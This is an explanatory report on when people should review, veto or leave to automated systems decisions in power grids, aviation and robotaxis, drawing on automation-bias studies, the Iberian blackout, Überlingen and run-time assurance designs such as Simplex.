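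Those experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, so their averages are a poor guide to current systems, but the distinction still matters for interpreting newer results. Mastrianni and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI, so their experiment cannot show whether the clinicians using AI made better decisions than the AI would have made alone. A company that already has a decision system needs to know this, because its alternative to human review is to let the system act alone.

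### Who follows wrong advice?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the public group was limited to people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. About half of the advice was wrong.

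In the easier trials with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%, but these figures probably overstate the problem. The 236 cadets each had five easier trials, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so there should be about 524 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have left out many trials in which the cadet already agreed with the advice. It therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting good advice when they were right from the start and kept their answer. Kahn and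 colleagues caution that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

Military training may have led cadets to follow wrong advice less often than the public did. But cadets were also better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly compared with the public's 52%, which is close to guessing, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public. Cadets still followed wrong advice less often after adjustment for practice scores, but the experiment could not separate the effect of training from that of other differences between the groups. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers almost equally often in both cases.

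Real systems are wrong far less than half the time, which may make their errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported more automation bias when advice was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A dispatcher who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be sound.

Operators can also admit that they don't know, and then call a colleague or gather more data. Advice can discourage this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know*", ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI usually got wrong. In one experiment without any reward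 for accuracy, the results were:

| | No AI available | AI available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Participants who earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one asked for advice less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, but they still almost never declined to answer. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in a control room, and the share of questions that participants without a reward declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Film questions are a harsh test because participants couldn't check the answers. Operators have instruments and training, so these percentages don't apply to them, but a confident answer on the screen could also discourage them from asking for help.

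### Rejecting good advice

Operators sometimes reject advice that matches their own judgement. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this with air traffic controllers in work on what they call strategic conformance, the match between how a system and its operator solve a problem. Controllers first resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft. They later saw the same conflicts in disguised form, with solutions that appeared to come from software. Some were the controller's own earlier solutions, and others were a colleague's different but workable ones. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often but still rejected some.

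Controllers may have rejected those solutions because they distrusted the software. They may also have preferred a different solution that day, since many conflicts have several good ones. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would also have to show the same solutions under a human colleague's name.

A designer could get operators to accept more recommendations by making the system imitate each operator, but it would then repeat that person's mistakes and so no longer provide an independent opinion. High acceptance is therefore a poor goal for a system meant to find options people miss.

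Rejecting correct information can be as serious as following bad advice. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Operators can decline to follow most of a system's suggestions without harm. Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from a route-planning tool called Flyways in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The airline then paid for a multi-year licence. Many of the suggestions were optional improvements, such as a small change of course to catch a better wind, and a dispatcher who ignored one still had a workable plan. We can't tell from the acceptance rate alone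 how many of the other 68% were worth taking.

### Skipped batteries in Britain

The same difficulty arises with one of the few large records of operators' choices. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs Great Britain's electricity grid. Its control room sometimes passes over a battery and pays a more expensive supplier instead, which the industry calls a skip. The control room skipped cheaper batteries 49% of the time in early 2025 and 38% of the time in early 2026.

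NESO's analysis found that individual operators' discretion had only a weak effect on skips, while the software's dispatch advice had a moderate one. Some skips therefore probably begin with the software's recommendation rather than with an operator who distrusts batteries or overrides the advice. If the software leaves out a cheap battery and the operator follows it, the record shows a skip but no override, and automation bias might even be the cause. The analysis relies on operating records rather than an experiment, and NESO was studying its own control room.

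An operator can also have a good reason to skip a cheaper offer. Suppose the grid needs 50 MW for two hours. A battery offers 50 MW at £80 per MWh but holds only 50 MWh, enough for one hour, and a gas plant offers the same power at £100 per MWh. If the plant takes an hour to start, the operator can use the battery first and the plant afterwards. But if the plant has to run for the full two hours once it starts, using the battery as well would only add to the cost. The battery may also be behind a congested line, or the operator may need to keep it charged for an emergency. A record that contains only prices would not show any of these reasons.

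Overrides need the same care. An operator may reject a recommendation because a crew has just phoned to report a fire near a power line. Both the recommendation and the override were reasonable, because the software had no data about the fire. The outcome doesn't settle who was right. If an operator overrides a plan with a 1% risk of a power cut and no power cut follows, the plan would probably have avoided one too. To judge an override, reviewers have to reconstruct what the operator knew and use it to compare both options. They should do the same for a sample of accepted recommendations, or they will miss the bad ones that operators approved.

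### When is review worth its cost?

A reviewer who catches most errors can still do more harm than good. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer catches six of these but also rejects 30 good ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 990 good recommendations | 960 | 30 |
| 10 wrong recommendations | 4 | 6 |

Only one in six rejections is justified. The share of correct decisions falls from 99.0% without review to 96.6% with it. Review can still be worthwhile because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. If M is the harm from a missed error and R is the harm from a needless rejection, review prevents 6M of harm and causes 30R. It is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a needless rejection. Counting the reviewer's time raises that threshold further.

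In the invented case of the overloaded line, suppose the system wrongly recommends waiting (€100,000) instead of switching (€21,000). Missing this error costs €79,000. If the operator needlessly rejects a recommendation to switch and uses the gas plant (€40,000), that costs an extra €19,000. The ratio of these two costs is 4.2, so this reviewer would lose €96,000 over 1,000 recommendations. If unserved energy is valued at €15,000 per MWh instead of €10,000, the ratio rises to about 13 and review saves money. Whether human review makes sense therefore also depends on the value chosen for unserved energy.

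The threshold depends on how often the system is wrong. If it makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer's habits stay the same, review is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 50 times as harmful as a needless rejection. If it makes 50 errors in 1,000, review is worthwhile even if the two are about equally harmful. The same reviewer therefore becomes less useful as the system improves, unless they also reject fewer good recommendations.

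A reviewer's catch rate can hide the most important errors. A reviewer who catches six minor errors and misses four that would cause blackouts has a catch rate of 60% but prevents little harm. Reviewers are likely to miss the serious errors when they rely on the same faulty data as the system, such as data that shows a failed power line as still connected.

Few organisations could know these numbers precisely. If a reviewer has caught six out of ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 26% to 88%, and the threshold could be anywhere from about 3 to 11. Trainers could plant 100 known errors in simulator sessions, and a reviewer who caught 60 would have an interval of about 50% to 70%. But people who expect a test probably look harder than on an ordinary shift.

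### Designing the screen so that people can check advice

Showing several options without a ranking gives operators a reason to compare them. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm and leave the choice to the pilot, much as GridOptions does for grid congestion. They expected this to make pilots look at the weather data but did not test it. They also warned that people might consider only the options on the screen and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

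Even a display without recommendations can influence an operator's choice. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion. Hanover was a bad choice because of heavy traffic, which the software did not take into account. One version of the software made no recommendation but highlighted unfavourable conditions in red, including slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports. The highlighting may have biased pilots. Colours and the order of a list can act as an unofficial ranking, so designers have to test those too.

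Another approach is to show the advice only after the operator has made a first judgement. The operator then has an opinion to compare with the system's, as many of the clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' study did. But according to earlier experiments they review, the delay can make people less willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong, so it can replace automation bias with needless rejection. Users also found such systems less useful. In one experiment under time pressure, people who saw the advice before making a judgement answered faster and about as accurately, so the delay is hard to justify when an operator has only a minute or two to decide.

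Mastrianni and colleagues cite some experiments in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and others in which explanations increased it. Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence in a system even when they consider the explanations poor. The effect depends on the type of explanation. It also depends on the difficulty of the task, because people are more likely to study an explanation when the effort seems worthwhile.

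An explanation is probably more useful if the operator can check it. For the overloaded line, a list of the factors behind a recommendation might include demand, temperature and line loading, which the operator already knows. A counterfactual explanation describes what would change the recommendation. The screen could show that switching is cheaper than using the gas plant unless the chance of switching causing a power cut exceeds 1.95%. An operator who knows that a breaker at the substation has been unreliable could then judge whether the risk might be that high.

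The screen should also make the relevant data hard to miss. Some pilots in Layton and colleagues' study planned the first part of a flight with the forecast map when they needed the map of current weather, apparently without realising which one they were looking at. Three of the pilots who could only draw routes never opened the wind display in the case where the best route depended on wind. Layton and colleagues recommended clear labels, combined displays and a warning when a route passes close to a developing storm. The system could also withhold any suggested route that passes too close to one.

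Trying to check every recommendation can make people less effective. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for errors there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' experiences but did not measure which approach caught more errors. Concentrating on known weaknesses leaves new kinds of error unchecked, so reviewers should still examine some recommendations at random.

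Designers cannot reliably predict how people will use a screen. Layton and colleagues had expected uncertain forecasts to matter in the Texas case, but they overlooked this issue in another case, where the computer's route passed close to the northern edge of a storm. They noticed it only when the pilots who drew their own routes stayed further from the storm.

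## When is there time to ask a person, and when should the system act alone?

A person's judgement can only prevent harm if it arrives in time. Engineers can estimate beforehand whether it will, using a time budget:

time left = time before harm − detection − understanding − decision − execution

In the invented case, the line overloads after 15 minutes. The software takes 1 minute to detect the problem, and the operator takes 3 minutes to understand it and 2 to decide. Switching the substation then takes 1 minute, while changing the gas plant's output takes 8.

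| Minutes | Switch the substation | Use the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the overload | 15 | 15 |
| Detection | −1 | −1 |
| Understanding | −3 | −3 |
| Decision | −2 | −2 |
| Execution | −1 | −8 |
| **Time left** | **8** | **1** |

If the result is negative, even a sound approval comes too late. The budget should therefore use slow response times rather than average ones. An operator who spends two minutes on the phone first can still switch the substation but can no longer use the gas plant.

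The budget also shows which step to shorten. Clearer screens speed up understanding, and remote-controlled equipment speeds up execution while leaving the decision to the operator. But people can only work so fast. PJM's dispatchers take 2 to 2.5 minutes to review a dispatch solution that the software has already prepared, so they could not do the same review in 10 seconds.

Experiments with drivers suggest that people stop assessing a system's suggestions when they have too little time. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies, each with 54 people, in which an automated car suggested a route, an overtaking manoeuvre or a way to avoid a collision. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers came close to the best choices available, given how people rate each outcome and how accurate the car was. With less time, they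 fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as always swerving whatever the car suggested. Asking them in that situation adds delay and little judgement. The 3.5 seconds applies to simple driving choices, and people in a control room would need far longer.

### Should operators always have the final say?

NERC said in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that operators should have the final say on actions generated by AI. This makes sense because operators may know things that the software doesn't, and they answer for the result.

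However, "final say" can mean either that operators approve every action, or that people decide in advance what the system may do by itself and keep the power to stop it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, call the second arrangement "human-in-command". Grids have used it for decades with conventional automation. Protective equipment disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, without an operator's approval. Requiring approval for every action would therefore be unworkable on any grid. The blackout in Spain and Portugal shows what can happen when people still do by hand a task that has become too fast for them.

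### The Iberian blackout: reactors switched by hand

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. The cause was excessive voltage, which makes equipment disconnect to prevent damage. Grid operators lower the voltage partly with shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Reactive power is the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth and supports the voltage. In Spain, operators connected and disconnected these reactors manually.

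The sequence below comes from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators calm the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
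| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW begins to disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage higher and caused others to disconnect. Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, and another 22 seconds before the two countries' grids began to lose synchronism.

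According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching involves several steps. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because the voltage dropped during the power swings. If an operator took 20 seconds to notice the new rise in voltage, 20 to choose a reactor and 15 to switch it, the first reactor alone would take 55 of the 57 seconds available.

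Slow switching was only one of many causes of this failure, and AI was not among them. Renewable plants followed rules that tied their reactive power to their output, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Several conventional plants gave less support than required. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, although some plants only had to stay connected up to that level. Others disconnected sooner than the rules allowed. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they do not show that connecting the remaining reactors would have been enough.

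The panel recommended that shunt reactors be controlled automatically, that generators adjust their reactive power to the voltage, that Spain keep to the narrower European voltage range, and that grid companies check the settings at which plants disconnect. These recommendations are not binding. Spain's regulator, CNMC, agrees in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that such devices should be operated to suit faster changes in voltage, but only after a cost-benefit analysis. According to the energy ministry, MITECO, the government has since approved a further €615 million of grid investment, partly to rely less on gas plants for controlling voltage.

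The companies involved disagree about how much the reactors mattered. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that its reactors worked correctly and could not replace the continuous control that some power plants were obliged to provide. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a US research institute, puts more weight on the control room, counting over 100 manual switching actions that morning and calling manual switching an ineffective way to manage fast changes. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored the review and have an interest in drawing attention away from power plants. But both accounts imply that operators could not have controlled the voltage by hand in those seconds. Reactors that switch automatically and generators that respond continuously would not need an operator to act.

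EPRI reports that France uses automatic switching for about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. Designers must make sure that such devices do not overcorrect and cause a new voltage problem.

A fast automatic action does not help if it addresses the wrong danger. Spain and Portugal both had systems that automatically disconnected customers when the grid's frequency fell. These systems worked as designed but could not stop the blackout, because their designers had planned for a shortage of power rather than a rise in voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

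People still had an important role earlier that day. According to EPRI, a generator had been declared unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it, and the number of plants scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. High voltage had already disconnected some customers at around 10:30. Operators then had up to two hours to start more plants, such as hydroelectric ones that respond quickly. In recordings that Endesa supplied, they discussed the shortage of such plants in the south and cited the market's price order as an obstacle to getting more. They may not have believed they had the authority to depart from it. A formal right to make the final decision would have helped only if they felt able to use it in time.

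The blackout is strong evidence against a universal approval rule, but it does not refute NERC's narrower position, because none of the equipment involved used AI. One argument for treating AI differently is that engineers can read a simple voltage rule and test it across its whole range, which is much harder with a learned policy. This difference affects how well people can test a system, but it does not give an operator any more time to approve an action.

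### San Francisco: too many cars asking at once

Approval can also fail when each decision is easy but many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how the company's robotaxis responded. The cars, which use machine learning, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

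Requests can pile up quickly when they arrive faster than staff can clear them. Suppose staff can clear 20 requests a minute, and 10 a minute arrive on a normal day. During a power cut, 40 a minute arrive, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take another 15 minutes to reach the front. Even if the rate then drops back to 10 a minute, staff will need half an hour to clear the queue.

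Waiting for a person to respond also reduces the time left to act, and testing one car at a time would not reveal this delay. Staffing for the average day doesn't prevent it, because the same event makes all the cars request help at once. The delay also makes answers less useful, since a gap in traffic that was safe when the car sent its request will have closed long before anyone looks at the request.

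The company could hire more staff, but they would have to be available within minutes of a rare event. Reducing the number of requests works faster. If the cars in the example resolved 60% of cases themselves, 16 requests would arrive each minute and staff could keep up. Waymo took this approach when it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights were out. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police.

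Reducing the number of confirmations is an improvement only if most of them were unnecessary. Waymo introduced them as a precaution when its service was small. If staff almost always agreed with the car, the company can drop most confirmations at little risk, but if staff corrected the car one time in 20, dropping them would let many mistakes through. Waymo's account does not give the correction rate.

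*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, focuses on what a car does while it waits for staff to respond. A car that has pulled over can wait a long time without causing much harm, but one stopped in a junction blocks others immediately. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith speculates that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He also considers other possible explanations, such as the cars losing their wireless connection or rejecting staff recommendations. Waymo's later account supports the explanation that requests had built up.

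People also made a slower decision that evening about the whole fleet. As city officials urged residents to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to park and brought them back in groups. This did not depend on anyone answering hundreds of separate requests.

### Überlingen: opposite instructions

When a person and an automated system both give instructions, whoever receives them has to know which to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system, the predecessor of ACAS X, instructed the jet's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend.

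The cargo crew followed the system, while the passenger crew kept following the controller. Both planes descended, and they collided about 36 seconds after the system gave its instructions. All 71 people on the two planes died.

The devices on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one climbs and the other descends. This fails if one crew obeys somebody else. The controller could not see what the devices had chosen, and German investigators later found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilots report that they are following it, the controller must not try to change their course until they report that the conflict is over.

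Nobody can properly compare two opposing instructions in half a minute, so the rule sets in advance which one to follow. It does not depend on the system being better than a controller in general. Controllers still separate the traffic in the minutes before an alert, when they can see more of the sky than the system covers.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

At Überlingen, the pilots still had to carry out the manoeuvre. A fighter pilot may be unable to, because a hard turn can drain blood from the brain and make the pilot lose consciousness. Other fighter pilots fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target.

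Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have had an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which uses conventional software. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map, and keeps calculating whether an automatic pull-up would still clear the ground. If the pilot has done nothing by the last moment when a pull-up would still work, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up and returns control. A conscious pilot can override it.

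By the early 2020s, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. These counts assume that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is reasonable when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving towards the ground.

The design depends on intervening late. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interfering by pulling up early. Waiting gives the pilot as much time as possible to act, and the system takes over only when it is too late to ask for approval.

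### Approval, veto or later review

There are three main ways to divide a decision between a person and a system that can act.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The system does nothing | Time is left even when people respond slowly, and a wrong action would be severe or hard to undo | Answers arrive late or pile up |
| Veto within a time limit | The system acts when the limit expires | Delay is harmful but a person can still check, the action is mostly reversible, and the system has tested well | Silence may mean that nobody looked |
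| Action with later review | The system has already acted | A person would be too slow, a late action would be worse than an occasional wrong one, and the system has tested well in emergency conditions | A mistake may recur before anyone reviews it |

A veto gives a person real control only if the time limit is long enough for them to notice the proposed action, understand it and decide whether to stop it. If the limit is 60 seconds and the operator needs five minutes, the system is in practice acting alone, but it will look in the record as if a person agreed.

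A simple comparison shows when speed outweighs checking. Let p be the chance that the system's choice is wrong, c the share of wrong choices that a reviewer catches, and q the chance that approval arrives too late. If H is the harm from a wrong action and L the harm from a late one, approval is worthwhile only if

c × p × H > q × L

In the earlier example, 1% of the system's actions are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors. If a late action does as much harm as a wrong one, requiring approval does more good than harm only when fewer than 0.6% of the reviewer's answers are late. If a wrong action is ten times as harmful as a late one, the limit rises to 6%. These limits are somewhat too high because they leave out the good actions that reviewers reject by mistake.

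The same comparison helps with decisions that are both urgent and dangerous. Sharma and Pursiainen, in a conceptual paper with no experiment, assign tasks that are too fast for people to full automation and high-consequence decisions to human approval. They don't say which rule should apply when a decision is both, as it was in Spain at 12:32. A late action may be as catastrophic as a wrong one, so severity alone can't settle the choice. It's better to compare how much damage each error would do and how likely each is.

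Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effects as well as the equipment. An operator can disconnect a reactor if the voltage falls too far. Operators can also reconnect customers they have cut off, but that does not undo the harm to someone who relied on an electric ventilator. A robotaxi can easily rejoin traffic after pulling over, but the effects of driving into a junction at the wrong moment may not be easy to undo.

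Tested reliability is the hardest condition to meet. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies takes about 3,700 tests without a failure, calculated in the same way as the earlier intervals. Real emergencies are too rare for that, so most of the tests must be simulated, and the simulator's errors affect their results. The tests must also cover the conditions in which the system will act. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that when operators in Spain followed an agreed procedure for calming power swings, it worked but made the high voltage worse. Software following the same procedure would have had the same effects sooner.

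Acting quickly can also outrun the tools that check for danger. EPRI notes that control-room software typically looks for risks every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. If an operator makes several changes in between, the grid may be in a dangerous state that no screen shows yet. An automatic system has the same problem unless it checks each change itself, so a fast system needs checks that are equally fast. (The next section covers the technical limits that can enforce this.)

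### Does emergency authority spread?

Critics fear that these exceptions will become routine. A company that trusts its software in an emergency will be tempted to use it on ordinary days to save staff time. The definition of an emergency can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it. EPRI describes how operators become less sensitive to a broken limit when earlier breaches did no obvious damage. If high voltage becomes common, a system that may act alone "when voltage is high" will often do so. Operators who rarely make the decision also lose practice at it.

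The usual reply is to define the authority narrowly enough that people would notice if it grew. A grid company could let reactors switch themselves when the voltage stays above a stated level for a stated number of seconds, record every activation, and have the permission expire after a year unless someone renews it. A rise from two activations a month to 50 would prompt a review of the trigger or the grid. The F-16 system is easy to limit this way because its trigger is a physical fact, that the aircraft will soon be too low to recover.

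People can reasonably extend an automated system's authority to routine decisions if they do so deliberately and have evidence about the particular task. ERCOT let its dispatch software assign reserves, a routine decision, only after staged trials. Success in emergencies alone would not have justified the change, because routine choices involve different trade-offs and usually leave time to ask a person.

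The objection still has some force when the organisation that sets the trigger also saves money by widening it. But requiring approval for everything does not remove the danger. An operator who has to approve hundreds of actions an hour will soon approve them without looking, and the system will then be acting alone even though nobody decided it should.

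## How can automated action be limited, checked and stopped?

When a decision system acts faster than people can review its decisions, engineers have to build checks around it. They can limit the size of its actions, test each proposed action with separate software, and let a simpler controller take over if the process nears a dangerous state.

### One grid action and three safeguards

Suppose the system in the invented case tries to relieve the overloaded line by lowering one gas plant's output by 80 MW and raising another's by the same amount.

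The software first checks the order against fixed limits. Each plant has a permitted output range, say 100 to 400 MW, and a limit on how fast an order may change its output, say 50 MW in five minutes. This order breaks the rate limit, so the software could cut both changes to 50 MW. If it cut only the first plant's change, the grid would have 30 MW too much generation. The software therefore has to keep the parts of an action in balance when it trims them, or the system has to calculate a new action.

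Fixed limits still work when the decision system's model is completely wrong, because they don't depend on it. But they can't stop a harmful series of permitted actions. A faulty system could lower a plant's output by 50 MW every five minutes, removing 300 MW in half an hour without breaking either limit.

The trimmed proposal then goes to an independent checker, a separate program that calculates the flow on every line, both on the grid as it stands and after any single failure. Suppose the action would lower the line's forecast loading from 106% to 98% but leave a second line overloaded if a nearby transformer failed. The checker rejects it, and the system tries again with 40 MW, which brings the first line to just under 100% and passes every test. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, people can rely on such a checker even when the main software is unverified,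 provided the two are properly isolated and the test is enough to ensure safety.

A checker that runs on separate software can still use the same bad data as the system it checks. A checker using the faulty grid model from Ohio in 2003 would have approved actions based on grid conditions that did not match the real ones. A checker also detects only the dangers it calculates, so one that tests only line flows would have missed the rising voltage in Spain.

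If the system carries out the 40 MW action but demand grows faster than forecast, the line's loading may keep climbing. Run-time assurance deals with this situation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its best-known form, the Simplex architecture. A monitor detects when the system is about to breach a safety limit, a backup controller continuously computes a safe response, and a switch transfers control to the backup when necessary. On the grid, the backup might be a simple rule that shifts output between plants in fixed steps, regardless of cost.

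The system must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still correct the problem. Suppose protective equipment disconnects the line at 120% loading, the backup needs two minutes to take effect, and loading can rise by at most 3 percentage points a minute. The backup must then take over by 114%. At 117%, the line could disconnect before the backup took effect. Switching at 101% would be safe, but it would often interrupt a main controller that was about to solve the problem cheaply. Control should return to the main controller only at a clearly lower level, such as 95%, or it could keep switching between the two. A real grid has many lines and voltages, so no single number defines the latest safe time to switch. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the difficulty of mapping the states from which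 a backup can recover as the main constraint on safe switching.

The backup also needs to work differently from the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant systems can share design faults, especially when they include learned components. *Certified Control* gives the Boeing 777 as an example of a better arrangement. Its complex main controller runs alongside a secondary controller based on the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design.

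Engineers traditionally prove the backup safe before using it, which is hard for many of the most capable controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably avoided colliding with each other. This collision-avoidance proof depends on the model of how the aircraft move, and a backup can't help against a danger that its monitor doesn't measure.

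### Asking for help in time

A system can also call a person before it reaches its limits. In the "Learning to run a power network" series of competitions, programs called agents operate a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 100 participants that also rewarded agents for warning an operator when they were about to fail.

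The simulation also represented the operator, as an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit. The budget grew by 1.5 units a day while the agent raised no alarms, up to a maximum of three. An agent with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait about 16 hours before raising another.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. The agent also had to name which of three regions was in trouble. For each simulated week, it scored 100 if it avoided a blackout and −200 if it failed without a valid alarm. If it failed after a valid one, the published rule was:

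alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| ÷ 25) × region factor

The region factor was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. The published results fit a more lenient version in which the fraction is squared. For example, a 45-minute warning that named the wrong region scored 56 instead of 40. Alarms made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

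| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to each overload and ran out of budget more often. In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the last warning came 10 minutes before the blackout, which was too late to count. Judging by the scores, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong region, so an operator would have known trouble was coming but looked in the wrong place.

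Better agents may be worse at predicting their own failures. Marot and colleagues tested a simple alarm that went off when one line was out and another was overloaded. With an agent that never acted, the alarm gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 failures. With an agent that took skilled corrective action, the alarm did so in only 10, because it wasted budget on problems the agent then solved. Simulating the loss of further lines in advance raised these figures to 21 and 13. They suggest that agents may need to learn when to raise an alarm instead of following fixed rules. No human operators took part, so the competition did not test whether a person could have saved the grid with 35 minutes' warning.

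A system that sometimes hands a decision back to people may also change how they treat its later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" instead of advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

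| Changed their answer to follow the later advice | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% who rated their own expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the second row could be due to chance, but the difference between the two rows was statistically significant. Among the self-rated experts, withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in trust rather than created new trust. When their first answer was wrong, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the experiment in the group that always received advice, but rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, in the group where the AI sometimes withheld it. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing up constant advice. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the researchers estimate that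 this explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the difference.

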